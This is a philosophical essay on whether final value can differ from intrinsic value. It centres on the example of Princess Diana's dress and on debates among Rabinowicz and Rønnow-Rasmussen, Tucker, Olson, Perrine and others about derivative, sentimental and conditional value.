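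In *Tropic of Value*, first published in 2003, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept that tropes may have final value alongside other things, but deny that the value of things reduces to the value of tropes. They had already raised the main objections to this reduction in 2001, and Olson answers them in his Swedish paper. One objection is that we can value a person's sense of humour without valuing the person. Olson replies that whenever a thing is valuable, some trope is valuable, but a valuable trope need not make its owner valuable, since a person with a valuable sense of humour may also be cruel.

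Their other main objection is that some attitudes do not fit tropes. We can rejoice in someone's happiness, which is a trope, but when we respect someone for her courage, we respect the person and not the courage. Olson grants this for the sake of argument, but he reads "for its own sake" strictly, so that a person we value for her courage is valuable for the sake of her courage and not for her own sake. He says the same about a skier who claims to value skiing for its own sake. If we kept asking her why, she would mention certain features of skiing, and those would be what she really values for their own sake.

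The strict reading rules out final value for any object that is valuable because of its features, including a painting that we value for its composition as well as the dress. Every valuable object is valuable because of some feature, so on this reading no object could have final value. The argument therefore has little to do with relations in particular.

Olson values the softness of a banana for its own sake but dislikes softness in an apple, and he concludes that the value of a trope can depend on the other tropes that accompany it. So final value can fail to be intrinsic even if only tropes have it. Olson's (2004) *Intrinsicalism and conditionalism about final value* argues directly for conditionalism, partly on the ground that intrinsicalism often locates final value in the wrong place. The disagreement about what has final value is therefore partly independent of the disagreement about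 what that value depends on.

### Two concepts of value?

Ben Bradley (2006), in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, suggests that the two sides are using different concepts of value. Those he calls Mooreans ascribe final value to states, such as states of pleasure, and think we should bring about as much of that value as we can. Those he calls Kantians ascribe it to concrete objects, such as people, and think that these deserve respect. Bradley argues that the two concepts play different roles and that one moral theory can include both.

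Tucker (2024), in *States of affairs and our connection with the good*, is willing to make a similar division. One kind of value comes in amounts and calls for promotion, while the kind that belongs to rational creatures does neither.

This division works well for people but less well for the dress. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that each of Napoleon's hats may be worth less if many survive, so they treat the value of such relics as a matter of degree. Yet the right response to the dress is to care for it, not to produce more dresses, and the dress is not a rational creature. Some of the dispute may be verbal, as Bradley says, but someone who adopts two concepts still has to decide which, if either, applies to the dress.

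### Tucker's concrete facts

Tucker argues that only concrete facts have final value. These facts exist at particular places and times and have causes and effects. His main opponents hold that final value belongs to abstract states of affairs, which exist necessarily and outside space and time. He objects that, on their view, nothing we have ever experienced or chosen could be valuable for its own sake. An abstract state about Lucy's happiness merely represents her as happy, and it would be strange if the representation were good and her actual happiness were not. He adds that the state of everyone's being happy is better when countless people exist and are happy than when only one person exists and is happy, so its value seems to come from the concrete situation that makes it obtain.

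This resembles the complaint about the cart and the horse, but Tucker does not side with the defenders of the dress. He thinks ascribing value to both things and states leads to double-counting. Suppose Linus is good because he is kind. Then it must also be good that Linus is kind, and we have two goods where there seemed to be one. We have to choose between things and states, and Tucker chooses states because we cannot do without them. For example, it is good that Lucy is pleased, but this cannot be Lucy's own value, which does not change with her mood.

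Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen would reject the first move, at least for the dress, since they deny that it is good that the dress belonged to Diana. They could also avoid double-counting in the same way that those who assign value to states do for the sum that came to 180, by adding up only the basic goods. They could count the dress and leave out any state that is good only because the dress is.

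Tucker also has a general method for handling apparent exceptions. When something seems to owe its final value to a feature outside it, the method assigns that value instead to a wider fact that includes the feature. For the dress, this is the fact that it belonged to Diana. The method will always work, so it is hard to treat its success as evidence. Tucker recommends it to people attracted to the idea that whatever has final value has it necessarily. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen are not attracted to this idea, since they think that even a ship's intrinsic value may depend on the colour somebody happened to paint it.

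## Is the dress's value borrowed from Diana's?

Even if the value belongs to the dress and not to a fact about it, the dress may get that value from Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen come close to saying this when they write that the final value of the dress, Napoleon's hat and the gun from Verdun "comes from the importance of another thing". In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* (2016), Tucker argues that value of this sort is derivative and therefore cannot be final.

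### Tucker's argument

Tucker does not believe that the dress is valuable *just* because it belonged to Diana. He asks us to imagine that she had been a villain. The dress would still have been hers, but he thinks its value would have been different. His argument runs as follows:

1. If Diana had been a villain, her dress would have had a different value.
2. So the dress has its value at least partly because her life and actions had value.
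3. If a thing has its value even partly because something else has value, its value is derivative.
4. Final value is never derivative.
5. So the dress does not have final value.

Zimmerman also concluded that the dress's value is derivative, but he took any helpful explanation of a thing's value as evidence that the value is derivative. Tucker's standard is stricter because it requires a second valuable thing, and Diana's life is a plausible candidate. So one cannot answer Tucker by pointing out that the dress's having belonged to Diana is not itself a further good.

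Tucker adds a step for Lincoln's pen and the mink coat. Kagan says that the pen has final value because it had instrumental value, and it had instrumental value because of the good it helped to bring about. Tucker holds that "because" is transitive, so if A is so because of B, and B because of C, then A is so because of C. The pen therefore has its supposedly final value because something else has value. The same argument could apply to the dress, with Diana's ownership as the middle link.

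Not everyone accepts that "because" is transitive. In Jonathan Schaffer's example, a ball has its exact shape because of a small dent and is roughly round because of its exact shape, but it is not roughly round because of the dent. The pen is not much like the ball, since the ball is roughly round in spite of the dent, whereas nobody thinks the pen is valuable in spite of the good it did. Conditionalists would do better to question the other steps.

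### Three accounts of final value

Tucker finds three accounts of final value among conditionalists and argues that each excludes the dress. The first, which he attributes to Olson and Krister Bykvist among others, is the fourth premise, that final value must be non-derivative. It is appealing because it separates final value from value as a means and value as a sign, since a thing has value of either kind only because something else has value.

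The second is the fitting-attitude analysis, with care as the fitting response. On Tucker's reading, a thing merits care for its own sake if we should care about it and the reason is not that we should care about something else. The dress fails the second condition if the reason is that we should care about Diana's life.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept the fitting-attitude analysis, but they need not accept that condition, which makes final value non-derivative by definition. They could say that Diana's importance explains why her dress merits care, but that we should still care for the dress itself. In *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, Tenen (2022) raises a related objection, that many ways of distinguishing the two kinds of valuing rule out substantive views about what is valuable for its own sake. He looks for a more neutral distinction in what we want and will when we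 value something.

On the third account, a thing has final value only if it contributes directly to the value of the world. A medicine contributes indirectly, because it makes the world better only by relieving suffering, and once we have counted the relief, the medicine adds nothing more. Tucker argues that the dress likewise contributes only because Diana's life does. But if the dress's survival makes the world better at all, it must add value beyond that of Diana's life, which is over and whose value a museum fire could not reduce. Diana's life might explain why the dress contributes without itself making that contribution. In any case, this account fits poorly with the view of Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, who doubt that the world is better for having the dress.

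Tucker applies his argument to most of the other familiar examples, including Napoleon's hat, handsome china and a racing car, but he exempts the untouched wilderness. The wilderness owes its value to the absence of people, and it is hard to see what other valuable thing it could get that value from. He is confident that intrinsicalists can handle such cases another way, but he does not say how. So even if he is right about the dress, the wilderness could still refute intrinsicalism. He claims only that the best-known examples give us no reason to distinguish final value from intrinsic value.

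### If Diana had been a villain

The villain case shows that having belonged to Diana cannot be the whole supervenience base of the dress's value. A villainous Diana's dress would also have belonged to her, so if its value would have been different, the base must include something about what she was like. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen can easily add this, and since the larger base is still relational, the value is still not intrinsic. It is less clear whether they must add the *value* of her life.

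Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen might say that Diana's importance is enough to give her dress value. They speak of someone "we admire or find important in one way or another", and their example of Verdun suggests that what is important need not be good. The battle was a catastrophe, and a gun that soldiers used there does not get its value from the battle having gone well. Museums also keep the belongings of tyrants. If Diana had been a villain of historic importance, her dress might have been worth keeping as evidence, though hardly worth cherishing.

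Tucker could reply that importance depends on value. Verdun is important largely because so many people died there, which was bad. Tucker's definition of derivative value mentions only good things, but he could extend it to bad ones. Instrumental value can already depend on something bad. For example, a vaccine is valuable because the disease it prevents is bad.

A better reply is that the two values may have a common basis. If Diana's life was good, it was good because of facts such as what she did and how she treated people. The dress's value might supervene on those same facts, together with her having owned it. Making her a villain would then change both values, even though neither came from the other. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suggested something similar for the mink coat, whose final value may rest on the property that makes it useful rather than on its usefulness. The villain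 case cannot rule this out, because we cannot imagine Diana's life losing its value while everything she did stays the same.

Still, Tucker's explanation is the more natural one. It is hard to explain why Diana's kindness to the sick should matter to the dress's value without saying that her kindness was admirable.

### Must final value be non-derivative?

If the dress does get its value from Diana's, the argument depends on the fourth premise. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen mention in a footnote that Brülde would reject it. He holds that all non-derivative values are final but that some derivative values are too, since a whole may be valuable for its own sake even if all its value comes from the value of its parts. Tucker is willing to make an exception for such wholes, but it does not cover the dress, because Diana is not part of the dress. But if a thing can get its final value from its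 parts, Tucker needs to explain why it cannot get it from anything else.

Perrine (2023), in *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*, draws a distinction much like Brülde's. Something has non-basic final value if it has final value only because of its connection to other things with final value, and basic final value if its final value doesn't depend on such connections. His example of basic final value is the enjoyment of a beer. A visit to relatives has non-basic final value, because it is good only through the particular interactions it includes, but it is still fitting to favour the visit for its own sake.

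The distinction is useful even to hedonists. If they say that only states consisting of nothing but pleasure have final value, they must say that a pleasant evening with friends has none, since it also includes drinking wine and playing cards. They can avoid this by saying that only pleasure has *basic* final value.

Perrine discusses facts, events and states of affairs and leaves concrete objects aside. He also thinks that non-basic value is related to basic value as whole to part. On his view, contrary to the fourth premise, a value can be final and still depend on another final value. But he gives no reason to think that a dress could get such a value from its owner.

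Tucker argues against weakening the premise so that value is derivative only if a thing has it *solely* because something else has value. The dress's value would then not be derivative, since it also depends on Diana's having owned the dress. But a knife's instrumental value would not be derivative either, since it depends on the knife's shape and the laws of nature as well as on the value of what the knife can do. The weaker premise would therefore admit the instrumental goods it was meant to exclude.

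### Grounds and enablers

Facundo Rodriguez (2024), in *A forgotten distinction in value theory*, offers conditionalists another way to resist. He argues that the debate has relied too heavily on the idea that value *depends* on something, because value can depend on things in more than one way. The grounds of a value are the properties that give a thing that value. Its enablers, a term he takes from Jonathan Dancy, are the conditions that must hold for the thing to have it. For example, on Kant's view of happiness, a good will might enable a person's happiness to be good without being what makes it good.

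Rodriguez uses this distinction to restate two conditionalist accounts of final value, one on which it is non-instrumental and one on which it is non-derivative. He argues that both are coherent if they are taken as accounts of what grounds final value. A thing's final value could then depend on the value of something else, as long as that other value only enabled it. The second premise therefore does not follow from the first. The villain case shows that the dress's value depends on what Diana was like, but not that the value of her life is part of what makes the dress good.

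Even with coherent definitions, the dress's defenders must also show that Diana's ownership grounds its value and that the worth of her life merely enables it. In their favour, a curator who protects the dress will say she does so because it was Diana's, and will mention Diana's merits only if someone asks why that matters. But the relics of more important people seem to be worth more, and a mere enabling condition should not affect how much value a thing has. Defenders could reply that enablers can also strengthen a ground, but then it is hard to tell strengthening a ground from being one. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also write that the value "comes from" the importance of another thing, which seems to describe a source rather than a condition.

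Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen knew that Dancy had drawn a similar distinction, but they set it aside as an "interesting complication". It matters a good deal, because if Diana's worth is a ground of the dress's value, the dress can have final value only if final value can be derivative.

### Is the value sentimental?

Tucker also suggests why the dress seemed to have final value. He thinks its value is sentimental, meaning roughly that it can arouse people's sentiments, as an old trophy or a letter from a friend can. He is not criticizing people who care about such things. But sentimental value is relative to persons, since a letter that moves one person may leave another cold, whereas final value is impartial. Sentimental value is not instrumental either, because a thing can have it without bringing about anything else worth having. Tucker thinks that if Lincoln's pen seems to have impartial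 value, this is only because it moves so many people.

Tucker thinks conditionalists overlooked this possibility because they made two mistakes. First, they assumed that whatever is not valuable merely as a means must be valuable as an end. He points out that a good toaster is good of its kind, which is different from both. Second, they inferred that something is valuable as an end from the fact that people value it as an end. He objects with an argument that goes back to Brentano. If something were good as an end whenever people valued it as an end, it would presumably be bad as an end whenever people disvalued it as an end. Since some people love what others hate, the same thing could be both good and bad as an end, which he takes to be impossible.

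The second charge is only partly fair to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen. They fault Korsgaard for not keeping the two notions apart, and on the fitting-attitude analysis a thing is valuable only if it *merits* a favourable response. If one person cherishes the dress and another despises it, at least one of them may be responding wrongly. But their discussion of the dress moves quickly from what it is worth to what "we" value it for, and they support the claim that it has final value mostly by describing how Diana's admirers feel.

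Tucker's own diagnosis also has a difficulty. Suppose the museum has displayed a perfect copy of the dress for years by mistake, and visitors have wept in front of it. The copy can arouse their sentiments, but they would feel cheated if they learned the truth, because they thought they were responding to a dress that had been Diana's. If sentimental value is only the power to move people, it does not explain why they would care about the mistake. If it requires that the object deserve their feelings, it begins to look like final value on the fitting-attitude analysis.

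Guy Fletcher argued in 2009 that sentimental value is a kind of final value. Tucker believes that Fletcher reached this conclusion by assuming that all value is value as a means or as an end. The fitting-attitude analysis can support the same conclusion without this assumption, but only if the relevant feelings can be merited and not merely common. A friend's letter may merit a special response only from the person who received it. The claim about Diana's dress goes further, since most people who would treasure it never met her.

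### Which kind of value is fundamental?

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that the regress from means to ends proves at most that there are final values, and that no similar regress proves that there are intrinsic ones. Korsgaard had suggested that if we trace the conditions of a thing's goodness far enough, we must reach something unconditionally good. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that a condition of goodness need not itself be good.

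Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also doubt that intrinsic value deserves its central place in value theory. Final value clearly matters if we should cherish, protect or admire the things that have it, but it is less clear why we should take a special interest in value that depends on internal properties, particularly since those properties can be as accidental as relational ones. Kagan joked that we might as well single out the value things have because of their 17-place properties, which involve relations among 17 things.

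In *From an Axiological Standpoint* (2019), Tucker defends intrinsic value as the basic concept. On his definition, intrinsic value must depend on internal properties, and it must also belong to states of affairs that have it necessarily. He thinks a basic concept must help define other kinds of value and matter in its own right. He also considers three things that conditionalists might mean by "final value".

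Tucker argues that if "value for its own sake" means value that is not instrumental, the category is too mixed to be of interest, because it includes being a good tennis player. If it means value as an end, only states of affairs qualify, because one can aim to listen to Lucy or learn from her, but one cannot aim at Lucy. He then argues that the final value of a state is always intrinsic, again by moving the value to a wider state, here from a friendship to a happy friendship.

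Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen can accept much of this, since they had already given up the phrase "value as an end". They called the dress's value "ultimate", and ultimate value is the third possibility Tucker considers. He thinks that even if objects can have it, the ultimate value of states matters more. Value theorists mainly want to rank lives, outcomes and possible worlds, all of which he takes to be combinations of states. We can also define a thing's instrumental value by the intrinsic value of what it causes or prevents, but he sees no comparable use for the value of pens and dresses. If Kagan is right that Lincoln's pen makes the world better, Tucker thinks we ought to care about the world's value rather than the pen's.

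This is a reasonable case if value theory is meant to compare outcomes. But a curator who can save only one object from a fire has to compare objects, and she may want to know which most deserves saving before she can say which outcome would be best. Tucker assigns the question of what we must respect to the theory of obligation, not to value theory. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen cannot separate the two theories so easily, because they explain value by the responses that things merit.
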